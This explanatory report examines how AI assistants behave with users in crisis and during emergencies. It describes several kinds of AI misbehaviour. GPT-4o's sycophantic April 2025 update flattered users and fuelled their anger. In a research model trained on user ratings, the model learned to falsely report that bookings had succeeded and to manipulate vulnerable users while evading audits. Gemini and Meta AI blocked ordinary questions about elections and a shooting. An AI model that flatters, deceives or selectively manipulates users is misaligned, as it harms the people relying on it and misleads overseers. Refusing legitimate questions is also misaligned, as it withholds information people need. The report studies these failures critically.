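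User reactions also influence which models OpenAI releases. In A/B tests, the company gives a promising new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the existing model. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, all of which are engagement in the sense used for feeds. OpenAI denied in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it aims to hold people's attention or measures success by time spent or clicks. A company can look at usage without trying to maximize it, so both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check how much usage counts when OpenAI decides whether to release a model.

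### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

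Some of the expert testers who try each OpenAI model by hand thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

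The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. If training on ratings teaches a model to please people, the users who test it will also rate it highly. A useful check has to measure something else, such as whether the model tells users when they are wrong.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, which was a quick recovery for a software company but longer than most of the fires and attacks described earlier.

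Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help, depending on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts return visits, it will count people who have become dependent on the assistant as satisfied.

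The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. The first attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave an early assessment that listed several changes that may have contributed. Neither reports the obvious test, which is the same update without the new signal. Training on ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the evidence is stronger that favourable ratings led OpenAI to release the model.

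Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an outside account of the incident, was prompted by a news article about people who began "spiraling" after conversations with a chatbot. The faulty update was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain harm that built up over months. Earlier versions of GPT-4o could have contributed to such harm, but the April incident isn't evidence that they did.

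### What models learned from simulated users

OpenAI described a model that had become too agreeable with users in general. An experiment from the year before suggests that training on ratings could also produce a model that behaves badly only with users who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

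In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk users out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. In other conversations, people described personal problems and a strong wish to do something harmful, and the model learned to encourage them.

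Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward such answers. Since many people with a serious problem would prefer honest advice, the researchers repeated the personal conversations with a mixture of users. Most were independent-minded, but a minority were easily led or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the users' descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

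Such a model would be hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the version trained on users of whom 2 percent were manipulable did no worse than the original. An auditor who posed as 20 randomly chosen users would have about a 67 percent chance of missing the manipulable ones entirely.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding conventional safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

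The results depend on simulated people whose reactions the researchers designed. The model was small, although the team found the same kinds of behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Except in the attempted remedies, the training rewarded only user ratings, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with several other signals. Williams and colleagues cite some support from real people, in a study by Wen and colleagues where training on human feedback led models to convince raters that wrong answers were right. But those raters were judging facts and computer code, and paid raters reveal less about themselves than users do. The evidence that models target vulnerable people therefore still comes from simulation, but companies have good reason to test for this behaviour.

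Frightened people vary in what they want to hear. In an emergency, a model trained on user approval that had learned to recognize people who reward reassurance might correctly tell most residents to evacuate but tell the most anxious to stay where they are. No one has tested this, but it could be done safely with simulated residents.

### People in crisis

Some users are in danger for reasons other than a fire or an attack. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the share has stayed the same, that would be about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026.

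The company also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change considerably, because small differences in method have a large effect when counting such rare signs.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT put anyone in danger. Any service with so many users will have some in distress, and some may tell a chatbot what they haven't told anyone else, which gives it a chance to help them. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, and by September 2025 it had begun switching some sensitive conversations to stricter reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

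OpenAI published results comparing an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. The baseline was the GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 in the automated tests and the older GPT-4o in the clinicians' comparison.

| Type of difficult conversation | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' estimate of the fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
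| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated results look much better than the clinicians'. In the first row, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, but clinicians found only 39 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from an older one. The two tests may have used different conversations, so their results needn't match. But OpenAI used the same written definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to grade it, so the automated score partly measures how well the model learned those definitions. The clinicians' figures are probably a better guide to how much the answers improved, although clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

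OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its suicide test, so the 9 percent failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9 percent of suicidal users. The company estimated that inadequate answers about self-harm and suicide in real conversations had fallen by 65 percent. It didn't publish the starting rate, so the number that remained is unknown.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. Tests that put only one question in each conversation would miss this, and the people in the worst trouble may well be the ones who talk longest. By October the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations, including difficult ones based on real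 cases.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was meaningfully less sycophantic than GPT-4o but gave no figure. Overall, ChatGPT seems to have improved between April and October 2025. But OpenAI designed the tests and has since replaced the models it tested, so these results can't establish how today's ChatGPT treats a person in crisis. Outsiders could repeat much of the work by writing long conversations with clinicians' help and running them through the ordinary app, including some in which the simulated user rewards agreement.

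### Tumbler Ridge

A company faces a harder decision when someone is planning to hurt others, because a good answer in the chat doesn't protect the intended victims. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker died by suicide.

OpenAI's software detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and human reviewers examined it. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold. It banned the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent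 planning", the standard for a referral at the time.

Some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted the company to alert police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). As with the GPT-4o update, people who had looked closely were more worried than the formal test required. We can't tell how good a signal their worry was without knowing how often staff raised similar concerns about people who never hurt anyone.

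The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to police. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had refused some violent requests from the attacker and answered others. Its journalist, who had reviewed large parts of the chat history, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI hadn't answered the question of whether its systems ever flagged the second account. A company that bans a user without making a referral may lose track of someone it was worried about, and nobody else knows there was a reason to worry.

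OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases. It no longer requires a user to have revealed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

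In her letter, she dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which seems to place it before the shooting. If the new rules were already in force, reviewing old bans might have brought the June account to light, but she doesn't mention such a review. A company could easily recheck old bans whenever it lowers its threshold, since it already has the list of accounts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting police about the mass shooter. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of a seriously injured girl has sued the company for negligence. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies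 accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*).

Eby said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. Without a referral, police lost eight months in which they might have acted. Whether they would have stopped the attack depends on what else they knew and what the law allowed them to do about someone with no identified plan. The documented mistakes were in detection and reporting, and they don't show that training on user approval, or any attempt to increase use of ChatGPT, contributed to the attack.

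### Missed threats and false alarms

Lowering the threshold for referring users to police will catch more dangerous people, but it will also catch more harmless ones who are writing crime novels, venting about their bosses or asking about attacks in the news. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation. The company notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

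Even accurate checks produce many false alarms when the danger is rare. OpenAI acknowledged this when it compared its detection of distress to a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million users are planning violence, and that the software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will flag 99 of the dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. If reviewers are also right 99 percent of the time, they will pass on 98 of the dangerous users and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so about ten in eleven people referred will be harmless. These numbers are invented, and further investigation would remove more mistakes, but the example shows why a company can't safely send its software's alerts straight to the police.

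OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. That may be right, but the total isn't enough to establish it, because a careless system would also produce many referrals.

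One case OpenAI linked to in support was the arrest of a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Those dates put his arrest in June, so his case wasn't among the third quarter's referrals. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversations.

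If the lawyer is right that replies were missing, the omission is a serious fault whatever the man intended. A violent sentence written in answer to a chatbot's question about a story can mean something different from the same sentence offered unprompted as a plan. A company that refers someone to police should send enough of the exchange for them to judge the context, including anything the assistant did to encourage the violent language. That record would also help reveal sycophancy.

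The case also shows how much harm a mistake can do. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, and a successful appeal can restore an account, but it can't undo weeks in custody. A child's life may also have been at stake, and a company that waited for certainty could have acted too late. The argument for telling police is strong when there is a specific threat against an identifiable person. It is weaker when someone has violent fantasies but shows no sign of a plan, and the more flexible criteria will produce most of their errors in these cases.

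People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to police, citing how private conversations with ChatGPT are. It is reasonable to treat these cases differently from threats to others, since a person at risk of suicide can often accept help, whereas the target of an attack doesn't know about the danger.

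Referrals are also becoming an important route by which private chats reach the authorities. From January to June 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the following three months, OpenAI made more referrals than that on its own initiative. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts. OpenAI sets its own rules for referrals, whereas a court or police force typically has to justify a request.

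On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that need less certainty about a user's intentions. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if nothing suggests that they are dangerous. Historians and crime writers will lose some useful answers, but this does much less harm than a mistaken arrest, so these rules are easier to apply widely. Ending a chat could still cut off a person who might have calmed down or accepted help.

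OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many referrals police found credible, how many they dismissed, and how many attackers had accounts that OpenAI reviewed but didn't refer. The last figure would include cases like Tumbler Ridge, which a count of referrals leaves out.

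### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other US states followed on 14 October. Florida's attorney general accuses the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. The suit alleges that the chatbot provided information relevant to planning a mass shooting. It also accuses OpenAI of designing a system that is addictive, particularly for minors, according to KPRC AM 950's *AI Report* (2026). The same article describes a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, on a former Florida State University student who allegedly used a chatbot to plan a shooting that killed two people.

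The eight later complaints also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They claim ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

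These are allegations, and they would need different kinds of proof. Chat records can show that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous information. Proving that the information caused a death is harder, because the person might have found it elsewhere or acted without it. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the states need to compare its promises with what it knew. Its admission about long conversations may be relevant to both sides, because it shows that the company knew of a weakness and that it disclosed the weakness in August 2025.

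Only the claim of addictive design directly concerns engagement. A chatbot can give a harmful answer because a filter failed, it misunderstood the user, or its training data contained something bad, without anyone having optimized for attention. Even proof that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on ratings wouldn't show that it optimized for engagement, since ratings don't measure time spent. The states would need records showing that the company chose a model or feature because people used it more, and evidence that this choice made the harmful answers more likely. Of the cases OpenAI has described, the April 2025 update comes closest, because the company gave favourable user tests more weight than testers' doubts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether increased use was among the results that persuaded it.

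## Emergency measures for AI assistants

OpenAI began repairing the sycophantic GPT-4o update by changing ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions). A company could change its assistant's system prompt within minutes of an earthquake, for example to tell the assistant to rely only on the issuing agency for the status of a tsunami warning. Other emergency overrides would change the assistant's search step, add a notice to its answers, or switch to a different model. The table lists the closest equivalent for AI assistants of each type of override that platforms have used.

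| On a platform | In an assistant | Who has tried it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting reliable sources | Searching official pages first, or reading an official data feed | Google, for elections | None for the official data |
| Demoting doubtful sources | Ranking new or unknown sites lower in the assistant's search | No public trial | None |
| Slowing spread | No close counterpart | – | – |
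| Freezing a feature | Refusing a topic, or giving links instead of a written answer | Meta and Google | Meta AI still gave some false answers; Google's lists of links no longer recommended official sites |
| Labelling | A notice that information is new and may change | Google, in search results | None |
| Handing over to people | Giving the number of a crisis line or emergency service | OpenAI, which also switches some conversations to a stricter model | None for the switch alone |

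### Gemini's election limits

The bluntest override is to stop an assistant from answering. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict its chatbot's answers about elections, and did so early the next year. According to 9to5Google, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and sent users to Google Search. Tech Monitor got the same reply when it asked how to register to vote in the UK, a question with a simple official answer.

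An assistant that refuses to answer questions about voting can't give anyone the wrong registration deadline, and a voter with weeks to spare loses little by searching instead. But someone asking about a fire may have only minutes, and search results full of rumours may be no better than the assistant's answer.

It is unclear how much of the restriction remains. AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini’s Political Responses*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, reported that Gemini still avoided political questions after OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their rules. Google has since moved towards answering such questions. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that the Gemini app and Google's AI search features would show polling places, registration deadlines and other data from state and local governments, and live results from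 the Associated Press. She didn't mention the earlier limits. Google may have lifted them, or it may have added official data for some questions while still refusing others.

### Meta AI and the shooting of Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally and killed a member of the audience. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024) explained that the training of Meta's assistant had ended before the shooting, and that early reports included confusion, contradictions and claims that the attack had never happened. Meta therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. People complained that it was refusing to discuss the shooting. Meta later updated the answers, which Kaplan admitted it "should have done" sooner. In a small number of cases, the assistant still gave wrong answers, sometimes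 asserting that the shooting hadn't happened.

Kaplan gave no times, so we can't tell whether these denials came before or after Meta lifted the block. If they came before, some questions must have got past it. A block works only when software recognizes the topic, and people can ask about a shooting without mentioning one, for example by asking whether Trump is in hospital. If the denials came afterwards, Meta had lifted the block before the assistant could answer reliably. In either case, the block didn't add information about the shooting to the model, so any question that reached the model could still produce an answer based on outdated training.

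The silence also looked like concealment, because the shooting was widely known. Business Insider reported that Trump and Elon Musk were among those who seized on Meta AI's behaviour. Kaplan denied that bias was the cause but understood why people might suspect it. Gemini also refused to discuss the shooting, because Trump was a candidate and its limits on election topics applied. Google told Fox Business that the chatbot was "responding as intended" (*Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*).

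Letting an assistant answer freely also had risks. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) found that users on X cited supposed answers from Grok and Meta AI to support conspiracy theories. One user said they had asked Grok for the odds that the gunman had appeared in a video from the investment company BlackRock. An assistant asked a question like this may invent a probability, which the user can then present as evidence.

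Meta could have avoided both problems with a short statement of confirmed facts: a gunman wounded Trump at a rally, one person in the audience died, and the investigation continues. Including the statement in both the generic reply and the system prompt would have given the model the facts even when the block missed a question. Someone would have had to keep the statement up to date, but that is much less work than checking every answer.

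### Replacing answers with links

Google tried a milder restriction in February 2026, while the US group States United was testing how ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews answered voters' questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that on or around 2 February, many of the overviews on election questions shrank from an average of 224.5 words to a nine-word introduction and a list of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of responses that mentioned a state's official election website fell from 55.6 percent to zero. The zero probably exaggerates the loss, because the shortened overviews may have linked to official sites without mentioning them in the text.

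Neither product made a verifiable factual error in this round of tests, so the written answers Google had removed seem to have been accurate, if incomplete. A list of links makes more sense when the facts are in doubt. But in an emergency, a frightened person would have to choose among nearly ten links. Google could help by putting the official link first and labelling it.

ChatGPT mentioned an official state site in 39.4 percent of its answers overall, but in 88.2 percent of its answers about polling places. States United explains that the assistant doesn't have the user's address and has to send people to the official lookup tool. Many evacuation questions are similar because the answer depends on which zone a house is in. An assistant could link to the county's evacuation map whenever someone asks whether to leave, even if it has found an answer elsewhere.

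Google's use of official election data in Gemini is the closest public example of an assistant connected to an official feed, but Google hasn't published measurements of how well it works. Elections are also an easier case than emergencies because polling places rarely change at short notice. It is not known whether Google's AI answers drew on the company's dedicated tsunami alert in July 2025.

### Labels and doubtful sources

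In 2021 Google began adding a notice to some search results: "It looks like these results are changing quickly." The notice appears when Google's software detects that a topic is developing rapidly and doesn't yet have coverage from a range of sources, and it suggests checking back later. Google introduced it in English in the United States and gave a search for a UFO video as an example. The company didn't report whether people understood the notice or waited.

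The same test could work in an assistant's search step. After the Bondi Beach attack, a search for "Edward Crabtree" would have found a few pages, all new and nearly all repeating one article. An assistant could have begun its answer by saying it had found no independent confirmation of the name. The test wouldn't have caught Grok's false tsunami cancellation, because established sources had already reported the warning and Grok got its status wrong.

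Demoting new sites would also have helped with Crabtree, because someone had registered the hoax website that day. But a town may set up a new page for shelter information on the morning of a flood, and an established newspaper can repeat a false claim. A company would do better to list local agencies' websites and accounts in advance, as Twitter eventually did when it exempted public alert services from its posting limits.

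Fact-check labels can also end up on genuine images. After the shooting at the Trump rally, someone altered a photograph to make Secret Service agents appear to smile. Fact-checkers correctly labelled the fake, but Meta's matching software then applied the label to the genuine photograph, which looked almost the same. An assistant that compared a user's photo with earlier fact-checks could make the same mistake and dismiss a genuine photo of a fire.

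### Switching to another model

OpenAI's override for distressed users changes which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router, software that chooses between faster models and reasoning models, which spend longer on a problem before answering. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. The Decoder reported that later statements extended this to sensitive or emotional topics in general. Willison (2025) quotes ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, as saying that the router decides separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

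The public evidence doesn't show whether routing improved the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 percent fall in undesired responses, but attributes it to an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI could measure the router's effect by sending the same test messages to both models and having clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

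One clear advantage of routing each message separately is that nobody has to remember to switch it off, unlike the measures Facebook withdrew in stages after the 2020 election. But a router that looks for distress would miss a resident who calmly asks whether the coast road is open. In public emergencies, the place and subject of the question matter more than the user's mood. A reasoning model might detect that two reports conflict, but longer reasoning can't make up for a search that missed an evacuation order.

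Sometimes a person has to take over from the assistant. An assistant can give a trapped or injured user the emergency number, as ChatGPT already gives suicidal users a crisis line. It shouldn't tell everyone near a wildfire to call that number, because thousands of calls about road closures could delay calls from people who need rescue. Reporting a user to the police is different because its purpose is to protect someone other than the user.

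### What has no counterpart

Facebook's virality circuit breaker slowed links that were spreading quickly. If an assistant tells 10,000 people in separate conversations that a road is open, there is no spreading post to slow, even if all 10,000 start driving towards the fire. Delaying an answer would also make little sense when someone needs it immediately.

The company could monitor users' questions for sudden surges. If a name that nobody had mentioned the day before appeared in 500 questions within ten minutes, an alarm could prompt staff to check the assistant's answers. The alarm would work even if nobody yet knew which claim was true. It would miss dangerous answers to rare questions, such as one about a bridge in a small village, so it could only supplement a check of official warnings.

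Correction is also harder, because outsiders can't attach a Community Note to a private chat. They can check an assistant's answers only with planned test questions or data the company releases.

A company that keeps its assistant's conversations does, however, know who received each answer. Beaty suggests that platforms notify accounts that viewed a post before it was found to be false. An assistant could do this more precisely by sending a correction to people who asked about a particular road in the past hour. The company would have to search private conversations to find them, but it could limit the search to answers its own model wrote about that road.

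An override is also more powerful and more dangerous when one model serves many people. A correction to the system prompt can reach every new conversation at once, whereas a fact-check on a feed comes after the rumour has been copied many times. But if an employee types the wrong county into the emergency instructions, the assistant may give everyone the same false answer. A second person should therefore approve each instruction, and the company should test it on sample questions before sending it out.

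### What European and British rules require

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its crisis rules, in Article 36 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), apply when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the European Commission can require such a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures to limit any contribution, and report on their effect.

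The company chooses the measures. The Commission must publish its decision, which can last up to three months, and may extend it by up to three more. It can also order the company to stop a measure that is no longer justified. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* explains that an earlier draft would have let the Commission declare a crisis alone, with no time limit. Lawmakers added the board's role and the time limit after 38 civil society organizations objected.

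The Digital Services Act's introductory notes mention natural disasters as well as wars, terrorism and pandemics. But a procedure that needs a board's recommendation and a formal decision is too slow for most fires and tsunamis. Hawaii's tsunami warning in July 2025, for example, lasted just under eight hours. Article 48 is more useful for such events because it lets companies and authorities draw up voluntary crisis protocols in advance, including ways to display official information prominently. Jahangir (2025) reported in *EU’s Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* that the Commission also announced plans in November 2025 for an incident and crisis protocol to help EU and national authorities coordinate.

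The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and that it is unclear how far the rules cover answers it gives without searching. This matters in an emergency because an assistant that doesn't search may treat someone killed that morning as still alive.

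Designation should also make ChatGPT easier to study. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data for work on risks such as threats to public security and health. These researchers could request data on how often ChatGPT searched before answering questions about a past flood, or how many of its answers contradicted the official warning.

In Britain, Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published in June, recommends that certain services prepare a written plan, decide which signs would indicate a crisis, and name a response team. Large services should also give police a dedicated way to contact them once a crisis begins. After the crisis, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the company should record its main decisions and assess whether the plan worked. The measures take effect only after a parliamentary process, and a company may meet its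 legal duties in other ways.

| | EU, Article 36 | UK, Ofcom's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a crisis exists | The Commission, on the board's recommendation | Each company, for its own service |
| Natural disasters | Covered if the threat is serious and widespread enough | Covered only if linked to a sharp rise in certain illegal content or content harmful to children |
| False but legal claims | Covered if they contribute to the threat | Not covered, unless harmful to children as the law defines it |
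| Time limit | Three months, with a possible extension of up to three more | 90 days |
| AI assistants | ChatGPT's search function from January 2027; answers without a search are uncertain | Covered only if the assistant also works as a service where users share content with one another |

Ofcom's measures would not cover a private question to an ordinary chatbot about a flood. Several organizations asked Ofcom to include disasters, misinformation and generative AI. It replied that the Online Safety Act limits its codes to illegal content and content harmful to children, so extending the measures to disasters with no link to such content would exceed its powers. Ofcom also excluded search services, citing limited evidence that they amplify such content quickly during crises. The false results after the Las Vegas shooting show that search can mislead people in an emergency, but not that it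 spreads illegal content on a large scale.

Companies could adopt the same kind of plan for their assistants without waiting for a law, and preparing it would be cheap. Ofcom's estimates for writing a plan, training a team, setting up the police channel and reviewing one crisis add up to between about £14,400 and £47,000 for a large service. That total leaves out staff diverted from other work during the crisis, and connecting an assistant to official feeds would cost more.

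Full Fact asked Ofcom to have companies prioritize reliable information during crises and keep written logs of their decisions. Ofcom recommends recording the main decisions and suggests a fuller log with reasons and times, but companies don't have to publish the log, or send it to Ofcom unless asked. Ofcom also acknowledges that a company may favour speed over accuracy and remove lawful posts. It considers a higher risk of such mistakes likely to be proportionate in a rare crisis. A log would let Ofcom check later whether a company had accepted more mistakes than it needed to.

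### Emergency alerts written by AI

All these measures depend on official information being better than the alternatives. Emergency managers now use AI themselves, which can introduce errors into an alert before an assistant reads it. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike.

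Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the manager had wanted people to focus on the danger to their county. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe that state and local departments already use it widely. If they are right, the bans may mainly discourage staff from admitting that they use it and asking a colleague to check its output.

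Bittle reports that emergency managers often use jargon and leave out information because they assume the public already knows it. An AI model could help by turning a technical notice into a clear message that tells people where the danger is and what to do, but it shouldn't determine where the wind will strike. The Alabama case illustrates this distinction, but one incident doesn't show whether AI-written alerts contain more errors than alerts people write alone.

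Before the next hurricane, agencies could test AI-written alerts by giving the same verified facts to human writers and to an AI model, then asking residents what they should do according to each alert. A forecaster would compare the alerts with the original facts and count any changed places, times or instructions. Until someone has run this test, an agency that uses AI should at least have a second person compare each alert with the facts before publishing it.

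### A proposal for tsunami questions

The proposed procedure below applies the measures above to the July 2025 tsunami warning for Hawaii. No company is known to use it. All times are Hawaii time.

The company connects its assistant to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's messages before any emergency. When the centre issues a tsunami watch at 1:33 pm, emergency rules start automatically for questions about Hawaii's coast. The rules don't depend on how many people are asking, so a popular rumour can't start or end them.

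An assistant can check the issue time of official messages to test a claim that a warning has been cancelled. For example, a resident who has seen Grok's claim asks at 3:30 pm whether the centre has cancelled the warning. The assistant retrieves the centre's latest message and confirms that it applies to Hawaii and that no newer message has replaced it. That message is the warning from 2:43 pm, so Grok's claim of a cancellation at 3:23 pm fails the check.

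**Answer with a source and an expiry time.** The assistant replies: "No. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's latest message, issued at 2:43 pm, puts Hawaii under a tsunami warning. The center expects the first wave at 7:17 pm. Stay out of the evacuation zone. Check again after 3:40 pm." The reply links to the message and the official evacuation map.

The expiry time limits how long someone can rely on an old answer. A person who asked at 2:40 pm would have been told, correctly, that a watch was in force, but the centre issued the warning three minutes later. The answer would have been out of date for seven minutes before the user knew to check again if it expired after ten minutes, and for 57 minutes if it expired after an hour. The company should also notify everyone who has asked as soon as the status changes, since some people won't check again.

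**Return to normal.** At 10:38 pm the centre replaces the warning with an advisory, a lower level of alert, and the assistant changes its answers. It doesn't tell people to go home, because local officials decide when an evacuation ends. The emergency rules stay in force for 19 hours and 25 minutes, until the centre cancels the advisory at 8:58 the next morning. The company records when the rules began and ended, which message each answer used, and any changes staff made by hand. It later publishes how many answers contradicted the official status.

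This procedure depends on officials, who can make mistakes, as health agencies did during the pandemic. Suppose the centre sends a tsunami warning by accident and withdraws it 20 minutes later. The assistant would repeat the false warning until then, and some people would walk uphill unnecessarily. That is better than letting the assistant overrule official warnings. Once the centre withdrew the warning, the assistant would notify everyone who had asked about it.

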